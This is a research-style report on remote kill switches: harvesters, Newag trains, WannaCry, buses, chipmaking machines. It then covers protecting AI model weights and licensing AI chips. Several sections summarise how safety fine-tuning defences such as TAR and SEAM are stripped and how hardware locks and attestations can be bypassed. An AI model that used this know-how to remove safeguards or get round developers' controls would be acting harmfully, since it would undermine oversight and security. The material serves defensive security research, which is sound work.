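In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied a farm equipment dealership in Melitopol, a Ukrainian city they had occupied since early March. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including John Deere combine harvesters at $300,000 each, and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. There they found that they couldn't turn the harvesters on because someone had locked them remotely, according to Fylyppov and Lister in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*.

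Nearly all of this comes from one person in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. DW provides some independent support. It reports that the dealer had been posting about the thefts on Facebook, and that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose machines were also stolen, commented that the machines had been remotely locked. The Drive points out that the reports do not identify who sent the command. Deere is an obvious candidate because it can control various functions of its machines wirelessly.

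The lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters, at least at first, but it did not return the machines to their owners. GPS showed that the harvesters had reached a village near Grozny, where no Ukrainian could collect them. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and would make some money even if they sold the machines for spare parts. London's phone gangs also make money from parts. Existing pirated software may have helped the consultants. DW notes that some American farmers use pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to get around the company's restrictions on repairs.

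Nobody has reported whether the consultants succeeded. The case is therefore decent evidence that a remote lock can initially stop a thief from using a machine, but it doesn't show how long the lock holds. With a harvester, a few months might be enough to make the thief miss a season.

The thieves also made the machines easy to disable. The tracking equipment was evidently still transmitting, since the owners could follow the machines to Chechnya. A government laboratory that had stolen AI chips would probably disconnect them first.

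### Trains that stopped in rival workshops

The best-documented case involves repair rather than theft. In spring 2022 an independent Polish workshop called SPS finished overhauling the first of eleven Impuls trains for Lower Silesian Railways. It had won the contract with a bid of about $5.5 million, roughly $750,000 less than the bid from Newag, the trains' manufacturer. After the train was reassembled, its systems showed that it was ready to run, but it did not move. The same thing happened with the second train.

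BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) reports that the railway had to cut its timetable because its six longest trains were out of service. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000-page maintenance manual did not mention one. The railway charged SPS penalties that eventually totaled 2 million złoty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland (2023).

SPS searched the internet for "Polish hackers" and hired a team from Dragon Sector, a group known for its success in hacking competitions. The team had access to the trains, two spare on-board computers and some of the computer manufacturer's software tools. It took about seven weeks to get a train moving. The team disabled both spare computers in the process, then made one working unit from the two. The train started at 8:42 one morning. The railway's representatives, who had been about to cancel the contract,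 were due at 9:30.

The researchers then spent months reading the software of other trains. They found several conditions that would stop a train, in different combinations on different vehicles:

- standing still for ten days or more
- spending at least ten days inside the map coordinates of particular workshops, most of them belonging to other companies
- having a component replaced by one with a different serial number
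- reaching a million kilometres, the distance at which the overhaul was due
- reaching a date in November 2021, when one train was booked into a workshop

The second of these is a location tripwire of the kind people have proposed for AI chips. It worked without an outside command, since the train only had to receive satellite signals and compare its position with a list. On one train, the on-board computer also reported to a modem whether the lock was active, so somebody may have been able to monitor that train remotely.

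The triggers were badly designed, and the one based on standing still also disabled trains that operators had only parked. Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector told the news site Onet he believed someone at Newag had noticed this and switched to a trigger based on workshop coordinates, because the failures of parked trains undermined the claim that SPS was incompetent.

The date rule was also faulty, because it checked the day, month and year separately. It stopped the train if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The train entered the workshop early and returned to service in January 2022, when the month was 1, so the rule did not stop it. The train stopped in ordinary service that November, falsely reporting a broken compressor. Woźniak adds in *Newag admits* that the lock releases the train on 1 December, stops it again on 21 December and releases it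 on 1 January. Because of the programmer's error, the train would be out of service for 21 days every year instead of stopping once.

Dragon Sector left that train unrepaired because its lock was in the program itself. On the other trains the group could change stored settings, but altering the program would have required a new safety certificate before the train could legally use public tracks. This legal requirement would not have stopped a thief.

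The team's tool for removing the locks also worked for other operators, which makes this a class break. The researchers examined 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24. Many operators came to them because a train had already broken down, so the share among all Newag trains may be lower.

Newag (2023) denied ever putting such functions into its software. It said that servicing trains it had already delivered brought in only about 5 per cent of its revenue, and that many companies had physical access to the trains after they left the factory. It suggested that a competitor might have interfered with the software.

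That explanation is hard to reconcile with the order of events, because SPS hired the hackers after the trains had stopped. Woźniak discovered that Newag itself states in its lawsuit that the Dragon Sector team installed no modified software. If some other competitor was responsible, it would have had to program several operators' trains to fail in independent workshops, which benefited Newag. Poland's national computer emergency team found the researchers' conclusions trustworthy, but no court has publicly established who wrote the code.

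Newag sued in Warsaw, alleging defamation and copyright infringement by SPS and the researchers and seeking almost 6 million złoty, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024). The hearings opened on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to close the trial to the public.

The European Court of Justice has ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (translate it back into a form a person can read) to correct errors, which includes switching off a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag argues that the researchers changed only a setting and corrected no error, so they had no right to read the code. Woźniak compares this to saying that a mechanic who tightened one screw had no need to understand the engine. There is no publicly reported verdict.

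Redford, q3k and MrTick, the three researchers Newag is suing, report in *We've not been trained for this* that by December 2024 there were also six official investigations, two of them criminal. They say train operators told members of parliament that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes.

Newag's customers did not leave, though its shares fell by as much as 17 per cent on the morning of the news and closed just over 6 per cent down. Nine months later, in September 2024, the region around Kraków signed a framework agreement for more Impuls trains. It placed its third order under that agreement in January 2026, for seven trains at 382.6 million złoty, according to Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026). Quartr's *Newag (NWG) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports that the company's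 sales grew by 50 per cent in 2025.

### Sellers in dispute with their customers

Newag denies having locked anything, but other sellers have openly disabled their customers' goods. In October 1990 Logisticon, a small Californian software company, was in a payment dispute with the cosmetics company Revlon. It used telephone lines to get into Revlon's computers and disable its programs, and two warehouses could not ship products. Revlon sued, according to a digest of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report preserved by Exploit-DB. Other vendors planted "time bombs", dead man's switches that stopped a program unless the vendor kept deactivating them.

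Logisticon's switch stopped the programs as intended, but it did so before any neutral party had decided whether Revlon owed the money. It also shut down warehouses whose goods had nothing to do with the dispute.

In its best-known use of a remote switch, Amazon deleted George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* in July 2009 from the Kindle e-readers of customers who had paid for them. Amazon had no dispute with these customers. A publisher had been selling the novels in the Kindle shop without owning the rights, and the rights holder had complained, according to a company statement quoted in eWeek's *Amazon Offers Refund for Deleted Copies of Orwell Novels*. Amazon refunded the purchase price. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* gives that price as $0.99 and the number of customers as almost 2,000.

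Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, called the company's solution "stupid" and "thoughtless". Amazon offered to redeliver the book with the reader's original notes or to pay $30, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Tries to Make Amends for Deletion of 1984 with Warm Words*. A high-school student who had annotated his copy sued, and Amazon agreed to pay $150,000, which went to his lawyers, according to *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009). The refunds had totaled less than $2,000.

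In the settlement, Amazon kept the ability to delete books remotely but promised not to do so again except under a court order, to deal with malicious code, with the customer's consent, or when the customer has not paid. The exception for court orders matters most, because a copyright owner who obtained one could still have a book removed.

A seller can also disable a legitimate customer's software by mistake. In 2018 Corel remotely disabled a photo-editing program after mistaking its licensed user for a pirate, which left his medical-related business unable to serve its customers, according to TorrentFreak's *Corel Wrongly Accuses Licensed User of Piracy, Disables Software Remotely*.

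### A worm and a ten-dollar domain

WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Each new copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered, and stopped if it got an answer. In May 2017 a stranger triggered this switch by registering the address.

A British security researcher known as MalwareTech noticed the address while studying a sample of the worm and registered it for about $10. He routinely registered unclaimed addresses he found in malicious software to track how far it had spread, and did not know that registering this one would halt the worm, according to Silicon UK's *WannaCry can be stopped but its impact has been felt worldwide*.

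Whoever wrote the worm may not have meant the address as a kill switch. According to Domain Name Wire, the researcher thought it was there to hinder analysis. When the FBI arrested him that August over different malware, some people suggested that he had planted the switch himself to become a hero. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, reviewed how the mechanism worked and rejected the idea.

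The switch also did not stop every copy. Many companies route their web traffic through an intermediary computer called a proxy. WannaCry could not use one, so on those networks it could not reach the switch's web address and kept running, as NVISO (2017) warned. Within days a variant appeared with a different address. msuiche, in *WannaCry*, describes registering that address too, which stopped about 10,000 infected machines in 76 countries from spreading the variant further. Yet more than two years after the outbreak, the worm still affected thousands of computers, according to Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*.

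Two design choices explain most of this. The worm kept running where the shutdown signal could not reach it, as would any device that waits for a remote shutdown command. It also did not check who had sent the signal. Requiring a digital signature would have kept MalwareTech from stopping the worm, so the lack of one was fortunate here. But if a chip maker's off-switch relied on an unsigned answer from a web address, an outsider could use the same trick to disable its customers' chips.

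### Yutong, ASML and the F-35

People have also worried about several switches that nobody is publicly known to have used, and the evidence for them ranges from a physical test to a rumour.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. It used a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that neither bus's cameras were connected to the internet. A mechanic has to visit the VDL bus to update its software, while Yutong can update and diagnose its bus over a mobile connection.

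According to ScandAsia, that connection reaches the battery and power management systems, so the manufacturer could in theory use it to stop the bus. Press reports went a little further. The Associated Press, as carried by Newsday, wrote that the test had shown the manufacturer "could remotely turn them off", while Ruter, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that the access "could be exploited to affect the bus" in theory. The test did find a route to the controls, but that is different from stopping a bus.

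Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the driving controls. This conflicts with Ruter's account of what the update channel can reach. Ruter's account is stronger on this point because Ruter examined a bus. Its test could not provide evidence about whether Yutong would ever misuse the channel.

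Ruter kept the buses and announced stricter security requirements for future purchases. The weaknesses it had found in the update platform were fixed before it published its findings, and it can isolate a bus from the network or hold back an update, Bus-News reports. The chairman of parliament's transport committee wanted Norway to stop buying Chinese buses, but 1,268 were already on order, according to MojaNorwegia.

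The evidence for the chipmaking case comes from anonymous sources. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to produce most of the world's advanced chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024, in an article reprinted by the Bangkok Post, that American officials had asked what would happen to the machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two sources said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that the company could disable the machines remotely.

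No one has publicly demonstrated this, and it may make little difference. The machines cost more than €200 million each and need many specialists, who would probably not stay through an invasion, as Evertiq's *ASML* points out. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already suggested that an invasion would leave the factories unusable, according to Innovation Origins. That would probably happen without a remote command, which would make it faster and certain.

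The evidence is weakest for the F-35 fighter. In early 2025 a rumour spread on social media that the United States could remotely disable F-35s it had sold to allies. An article on the website of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, calls the rumour unsubstantiated. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme announced, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to Gizmodo, Canada was reviewing its order at the time and Portugal's defence minister had also expressed doubts, but neither government had mentioned a kill switch.

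The denial is probably true, but it doesn't solve the allies' problem. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, keep key rights to the technical data, and that the supply chain is still centred on the United States. An air force cut off from parts and software support could fly for a while, then less and less, so withdrawing support would work like a slow dead man's switch without anyone having to build one. AI chips also depend on their maker's software and spare parts, but a buyer who needs a chip for only a year or two can do without them for longer than an air force can.

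### Who holds the connection

Most of these switches started out as a convenience. Remote access lets farmers track their tractors and saves bus companies the cost of calling a mechanic to update software. But a manufacturer that can rewrite a machine's software remotely can usually make the machine stop, even if no one has written a stop command yet. It is therefore more useful to ask who can install updates and whether the owner can refuse them than to ask a supplier whether its product contains a kill switch.

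An owner who can refuse updates, as Ruter can, can prevent the manufacturer from disabling a machine remotely, but so can a thief. A tripwire inside the machine, like the one in Newag's trains, avoids this problem because it needs no connection. However, it can also be triggered by innocent behavior. Newag's tripwire reacted when a train had stood still for ten days, and no one checked whether the train was in a rival's workshop or just parked.

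Whoever controlled the switch was often also a party to the dispute. Logisticon decided on its own that Revlon had not paid, and Corel decided that its customer was a pirate. Both customers could complain only after their businesses had stopped. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least let a company go to court, though its model would be off in the meantime.

Whether a seller tells people about a lock can be a clue to its purpose. A lock against theft works better when people know about it, since a thief who knows that a harvester won't start may leave it where it is. The reports about ASML's machines could discourage an invader in the same way. According to the researchers, Newag's locks were meant to make rival workshops look incompetent, which would work only as long as nobody knew why the trains wouldn't move.

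Most buyers who learned of a kill switch kept their supplier and asked for better terms. Few manufacturers make trains and buses, and the contracts run for years, which makes it hard to change suppliers. Buyers of AI chips may respond differently, because a suspicious government can promote a domestic supplier, as China could in its 2025 dispute with Nvidia over the H20 chip.

### What nobody reports

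These cases can't show how often remote disabling works, because both successes and failures go unreported. Journalists hear about a remote lock when it angers a customer or embarrasses an army. A dealer who locks a stolen tractor and quickly recovers it gets no press coverage, and a government that had disabled an enemy's equipment would have reason to keep the method secret so that it could use it again. If the consultants in Russia did get the harvesters running, they also had good reason to keep quiet.

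Some of the claims that reach the press are impossible to check. In 2024 Ramzan Kadyrov, who rules Chechnya, accused Elon Musk of remotely disabling a Tesla Cybertruck that Kadyrov said he had fitted with a machine gun and sent to the war in Ukraine. Tesla had not commented when Bloomberg reported the claim in *Chechen Leader Kadyrov Says Musk Remotely Disabled Cybertruck* (2024). An ordinary breakdown would have looked the same to the driver, and any records that could settle the matter belong to Tesla.

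Hidden switches are the hardest to count. Newag says in its defence that customers inspected these trains in detail before accepting them. Either the inspectors missed the locks or somebody added them later. The operators found out only because a workshop facing ruinous penalties paid outsiders to read the code.

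## Experiments on locking model weights to hardware

A train or harvester can have a built-in lock because the same machine checks for the trigger condition and shuts down when it is met. Model weights are only a file, and someone who steals them chooses the processor and software that run them. A developer can store a check with the weights, but the thief's software would have to enforce it.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) considers the simplest such check, a program that runs the model only after verifying a digital signature for each answer. Anyone who has the file can delete the check, as attackers did with software that checked for a dongle, and run the original model without it.

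Encryption is stronger, but a processor normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. The exception is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on numbers that stay encrypted. According to Cheng and colleagues, this is often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. *CryptoTensors* (2025) reports that even a model with about 100 million weights needs several minutes for each pass through its calculations. A language model makes roughly one pass for every word or part of a word it writes, so at three minutes per pass, a 100-word answer would take at least five hours.

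Researchers have therefore tried other approaches. Some release the decryption key only after verifying the hardware's identity, some alter the weights so that they work only on a particular device, and some train the model to resist modification.

### Releasing the key to attested hardware

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design in which the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) . Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. A separate computer system, the key service, controls the decryption key. In the common version of the design, the key reaches the weights as follows:

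1. The developer encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with another, which stays in the key service. The encrypted weights can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A server starts the program that will run the model inside a TEE, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program.
3. The program copies in the encrypted weights and opens a secure connection to the key service.
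4. It sends the service a signed attestation, which contains the fingerprint and a temporary public key, along with the encrypted key to the weights.
5. The service checks the signature and whether the developer has approved that program.
6. If so, it decrypts the key to the weights, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back. The server's owner passes this message along but can't read it.
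7. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The developer can later withdraw its approval of a program, and must do so when someone finds a flaw in it. Otherwise, an attacker could run the old version and still receive the key.

Security depends largely on who controls the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could grant himself access by editing a policy. A developer that runs the service on its own machine avoids this risk but has to build and guard the service itself. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite guidelines from the research institute RAND that require a TEE to generate the key and keep it inside. They also suggest leaving the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load such a model.

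| Where the weights are | What protects them | What could still expose them |
|---|---|---|
| At rest, in storage | Encryption, with the key kept elsewhere | An unencrypted backup, or a key that leaks later |
| In transit, between machines or chips | Encryption of the connection | A key service that trusts an impostor |
| In use, in a processor's memory | The TEE | Flaws in the TEE or its software, and physical attacks |

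RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encryption both at rest and in transit. This protects well against an intruder who only copies files from storage, but he can keep the encrypted file and hope to decrypt it later, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as a risk. If he also recorded the messages that carried the key, he would only have to break the public-key encryption protecting them. US agencies' December 2026 warning about flaws in some cryptographic systems gives more reason to take that possibility seriously.

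Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted while in use. AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted even in a GPU's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to a GPU can recover unencrypted weights from its memory even when the confidential computing features are on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe decrypted data as sitting in the GPU's private memory. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not audit security, so their statement is weak evidence.

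A thief might be able to get the key without attacking a GPU, by sending the key service a forged attestation like the one in the TEE.fail research.

### A small cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models on one server with the protection on and with it off. The server had eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and both runs used the same disks and software.

| Work | Loss of speed with protection on |
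|---|---|
| Answering questions, well-configured software, four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Answering questions, unmodified software, one GPU | 34–39% |
| Training a model, eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPUs calculate about as fast as before. The main delay on a single GPU comes from the server's instructions, which travel through an encrypted channel and each take about 0.012 milliseconds longer. In one test the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51, or about 50 per cent. When a test program bundled its instructions, its slowdown fell from 141 per cent to 4 per cent. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds further delay, which better software can reduce but not remove.

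*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that in earlier tests on Nvidia's older H100, much of the overhead also came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU.

For a developer with 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, a 3 per cent loss of speed is equivalent to losing 300 chips, worth $9 million. At 35 per cent, the loss would be 3,500 chips, worth $105 million, which would tempt most companies to switch the protection off. The vendor has an interest in a low figure and tested only one machine, but its method was sound and it published the unfavourable results too. Speed is no longer a good reason to leave weights unprotected while a model answers questions.

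### Hardware built for weights

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Protecting AI systems with trusted execution environments (TEEs) ranked fourth. But Gekker and colleagues write that today's TEEs were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. A "secure weight module", a device that might withstand such attacks, ranked eighth.

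The module would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant box. It would have no operating system and accept only a few commands, none of which could output the weights. Designers might be able to prove some of its security properties mathematically, which is impractical for an ordinary GPU.

The module is still a proposal. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against a powerful state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete device is probably several years from production. One difficulty, according to Reuel and colleagues, is that cooling and fast connections between chips have to pass through the protective enclosure. Even a perfect module would have to output answers, and a competitor who collected enough of them could train an imitation of the model.

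The company Taalas goes further by building a model's weights permanently into a chip's transistors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports a speed of about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user, roughly ten times that of a GPU. To get the model from such a chip, a thief would have to steal the chip or find a way to read its circuits. But the manufacturer needs the weights to make the chip, so there is still a file to steal. The developer can't update the model without making new chips, and a stolen chip keeps working.

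### Weights that fit one device

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tried to make model weights useless on unauthorised devices without relying on a key service. They assumed a thief who has the weights but not the authorised hardware, and did not consider attackers with physical access to that hardware.

Their "hard" locks turn some peculiarity of the authorised chip into a key, which they use to encrypt or shuffle the weights. The chip measures itself each time it loads the model and reverses the change. They considered three sources for this key:

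- the number of clock cycles the chip takes to do a set of additions
- the tiny rounding errors it makes in a series of calculations
- the pattern of ones and zeros in part of its memory when it is switched on

"Soft" locks retrain the model to work only with settings that the authorised hardware handles efficiently. One kind requires a particular share of the weights to be set to zero, a step known as pruning, and another requires a particular number format. A thief with other hardware must accept wrong answers or imitate the right settings in software.

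| Lock | Model and task | Accuracy when authorised | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | ResNet18, ten kinds of picture | 95.4% | 10% |
| Soft, pruning | ResNet50, 100 kinds of picture | 78% | 1% |
| Soft, pruning | BERT, positive or negative film reviews | 93% | 50% |
| Soft, number format (16-bit to 8-bit) | ResNet18, pictures | 90% | 28% |
| Soft, number format (8-bit to another 8-bit) | ResNet18, pictures | 47% | 41% |

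The first three locks reduced the model's accuracy to chance for unauthorised users, with almost no effect on authorised ones. The last lock failed because it made the model useless for everyone. For the soft locks, "otherwise" means the wrong setting, which the researchers could simulate without a different chip. The models were also small. BERT has roughly 100 million weights, about a ten-thousandth of the trillion in earlier examples.

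The time needed to break a hard lock depends on how many values the key could have. Clifford and colleagues estimate that trying every possible key on their small model would take between 0.3 × 2*ᵇ* and 2.7 × 2*ᵇ* seconds of processor time, where *b* is the key's length in bits. The clock-cycle key has at most 20 bits, so the search would take between about four and 33 days on one processor, or less than eight hours on 100. A larger model would take longer, because with the better locking methods the attacker has to run the model to test each guess. The memory pattern could supply a key of more than 256 bits, which would be too long to guess, but Clifford and colleagues noted on a 2025 poster that this method needs firmware support that is missing.

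A thief may not need to guess the key, because they could buy a chip that produces it. Two different Nvidia chips, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, produced the same clock-cycle key, so this kind of lock ties a model to a family of chips. Locking each copy to a single chip would solve that problem, but the developer would then need a new copy whenever a chip broke.

The keys can also change when they shouldn't. On two older types of chip, the clock-cycle count varied, and the rounding errors changed with the version of the AI software. An ordinary update could therefore lock out an honest user. Clifford and colleagues suggest tolerating small variations, but that would give an attacker fewer keys to try.

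Soft locks are weaker. Imitating the right settings in software roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights, which would hardly stop a thief who had avoided a $100 million development cost. Retraining recovered most of the accuracy of some locked image models after about five passes through the training data, though others never fully recovered. An alteration that needed less computation sometimes worked as well. Clifford and colleagues state that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

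Some other designs use a secret key in protected hardware instead of a measured peculiarity of the hardware. *LLA* (2025) does this for generative models and assumes that anyone may see the locked weights. *Tessera* (2026) ties the encrypted weights on a small device to a key that identifies that device. It does not try to defend against attacks that deduce secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and its current version would not detect someone corrupting the encrypted weights in memory. These designs avoid the short keys but depend on the kind of tamper-resistant hardware that attackers have repeatedly bypassed.

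### Permission for every question

Cheng and colleagues wanted to let people download a model and run it on their own computers, but only with the owner's permission for each question. They call this OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal). The user sends the owner a code computed from the question, and the owner returns a permission that works for that question alone. Without it, the model gives bad answers. The check has to be built into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would cost as much as training the model again.

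They describe several ways to build this, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Method | What has to be true | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled code | Attackers won't untangle it | No proof of security |
| TEE | The hardware is sound and the manufacturer honest | Physical attacks, as on current servers |
| Homomorphic encryption | Some well-studied mathematical problems are hard | Far too slow for large models |
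| Indistinguishability obfuscation | It works for this kind of model | Far too slow for any model |

Cheng and colleagues also prove that no version can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because he can use the answers to build a copy. The number of answers that would suffice grows in proportion to

(*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²,

where *d* measures the model's complexity, *ε* is the error the attacker will accept and *δ* is his chance of failure. Halving the acceptable error therefore quadruples the number of answers. An owner could respond by limiting how many permissions each customer gets. The formula ignores the computing power needed to learn from the answers, so a real attacker could find copying much harder than it suggests.

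OML 1.0, the version that was built, detects unreported use of a model but does not stop anyone from running it. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions. Companies that host the model put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services, and a correct response with no matching report proves a violation. If a company hides a fraction *α* of its use, its chance of escaping *n* such tests is (1 − *α*)*ⁿ*. A company that hid a tenth of its use would have about a 1 in 200 chance of escaping 50 tests.

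In experiments on a model with about seven billion weights, the owner could add around 1,000 secret questions with little loss of quality. When the owner added up to 2,000, at least half survived ordinary retraining. The method could work well against a business that sells access to the model. But a thief who runs the model privately has paid no deposit, and no inspector can send him questions.

### Training a model to resist changes

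Other research concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone can undo this with a little further training (fine-tuning). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR, which simulates such fine-tuning while the developer is still training the model and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests afterwards. The paper reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even with hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

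A later method, SEAM, produces what its inventors call "self-destructing" models. It arranges the weights so that changes that make the model better at harmful tasks also make it worse at everything else. An attacker should end up with a useless model.

Independent tests have been discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering attack. They tried many settings for each attack and counted only those that lowered the model's score on a general test of ability by no more than a tenth. Every model was seriously vulnerable to at least one attack, with a worst result above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

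*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that attackers can get past both TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning. Attack success rates, which had mostly been below 10 per cent, rose to between 16 and 96 per cent, depending on the model and the test. TAR generally held up better than SEAM. Kuo and colleagues explain that the safeguards suppress harmful knowledge but leave it in the weights. They added their own defence, which reduced the success rates by 10 to 20 per cent.

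The policy paper *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is more hopeful, calling TAR and similar methods promising, though early-stage and technically demanding. Methods improve, and a defence that makes attackers work harder has some value. But Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often claimed their defences resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while the best result in outsiders' tests was several hundred steps.

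These results are only weak evidence about theft, because the defences are meant to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks, whoever runs it. Someone who steals a model to write software or answer customers' questions may never run into them. Even a perfect version of TAR would leave the thief with a useful model. TAR's weaknesses also do not show that encrypted weights are easy to decrypt.

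The results are more relevant to the idea of training a model to detect theft and stop working. That behaviour would also be in the weights, where a thief could look for ways to remove it. If an attempt ruined one copy, the thief could start again with another.

### What happens to an offline copy

A developer may want its model weights to stop working if someone steals them from its data centre. The trigger might be a wrong location, an unfamiliar chip, an expired date or a command from the developer. If the check runs on the thief's computer, he can falsify the location, chip or date and block the command.

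A check in protected hardware is more reliable, but it works only while the weights stay inside that hardware. The effect of cutting off the key therefore depends on whether the thief has a usable copy of the weights outside it.

| What the thief has | What happens when the developer cuts off the key |
|---|---|
| The encrypted weights only | They remain useless, unless he gets the key some other way or breaks the encryption |
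| A server with the weights loaded in a TEE | The model is lost when the server restarts, unless he has already extracted the weights |
| The encrypted weights and the key | Nothing |
| The decrypted weights | Nothing |

In the first case, the weights never work for the thief, so nothing has to disable them. This is the most dependable protection, since it needs no trigger and no connection. The second case could become a dead man's switch if the program in the trusted execution environment (TEE) erased the weights unless the key service renewed its permission every day. The switch would work only as long as the TEE remained secure. Tamper-responding hardware could also erase the key if someone opened its enclosure.

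The protection also creates a risk for the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready, because a leftover copy would be easier to steal. But if the developer then lost the key, it would lose a model that might have cost more than $100 million. The developer could keep a backup of the key, but would have to guard it as carefully as the weights.

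Clifford and colleagues demonstrated weights that fail without the right device, and SEAM is designed to make a model deteriorate when someone retrains it for harm. Neither showed that weights can disable themselves once a thief has a decrypted copy offline. Someone may have tried to show this elsewhere, perhaps in secret. A convincing test would give skilled attackers a working copy, their own computers, as many backups as they liked and several months to try to keep the model running.

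## Designs for off-switches in AI chips

A thief who has decrypted a model's weights still needs chips to run them. Several designs therefore put the self-disabling mechanism in the chip, which would stop computing unless its owner kept renewing a licence. Engineers call this offline licensing, because the chip can check a licence without an internet connection.

### How offline licensing works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. The licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, such as 10¹⁵, which would last about eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip counts down as it works and halts at zero.

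The chip also has to record which licences it has used, or its owner could reuse one forever. The record must be in memory that the owner can't rewrite, and an AI chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits would cover five years only if each licence lasted about 18 days.

A chip can avoid keeping this record if it makes up a new random number for each request. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, uses that method:

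1. When the chip is switched on, its usage allowance is zero, so it can't do any useful work.
2. The chip generates a fresh random number of 128 bits, and the owner sends it to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and checks that the licence matches the number it generated.
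5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the chip stops until it gets another licence.

An old licence matches an old number, so it doesn't work. If the data centre has no outside connection, staff can carry the numbers out and the licences in on a storage device. Petrie suggests making licences last for days so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips at once.

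Some of this technology already exists in commercial products. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the 2025 workshop report, cites Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock some of a processor's functions. Nvidia's H100 rejects firmware that lacks the right signature, as well as older versions with known flaws. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a trial version of the licensing firmware would take about three months to write and a sturdier one about six.

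He thought it would be simpler than the limit Nvidia put on some graphics cards in 2021 to make them worse at mining cryptocurrency, because a licence check doesn't have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. But within weeks of launching the first card, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from it, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash published software that removed the limit from most of the others.

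### Thousands of switches on one chip

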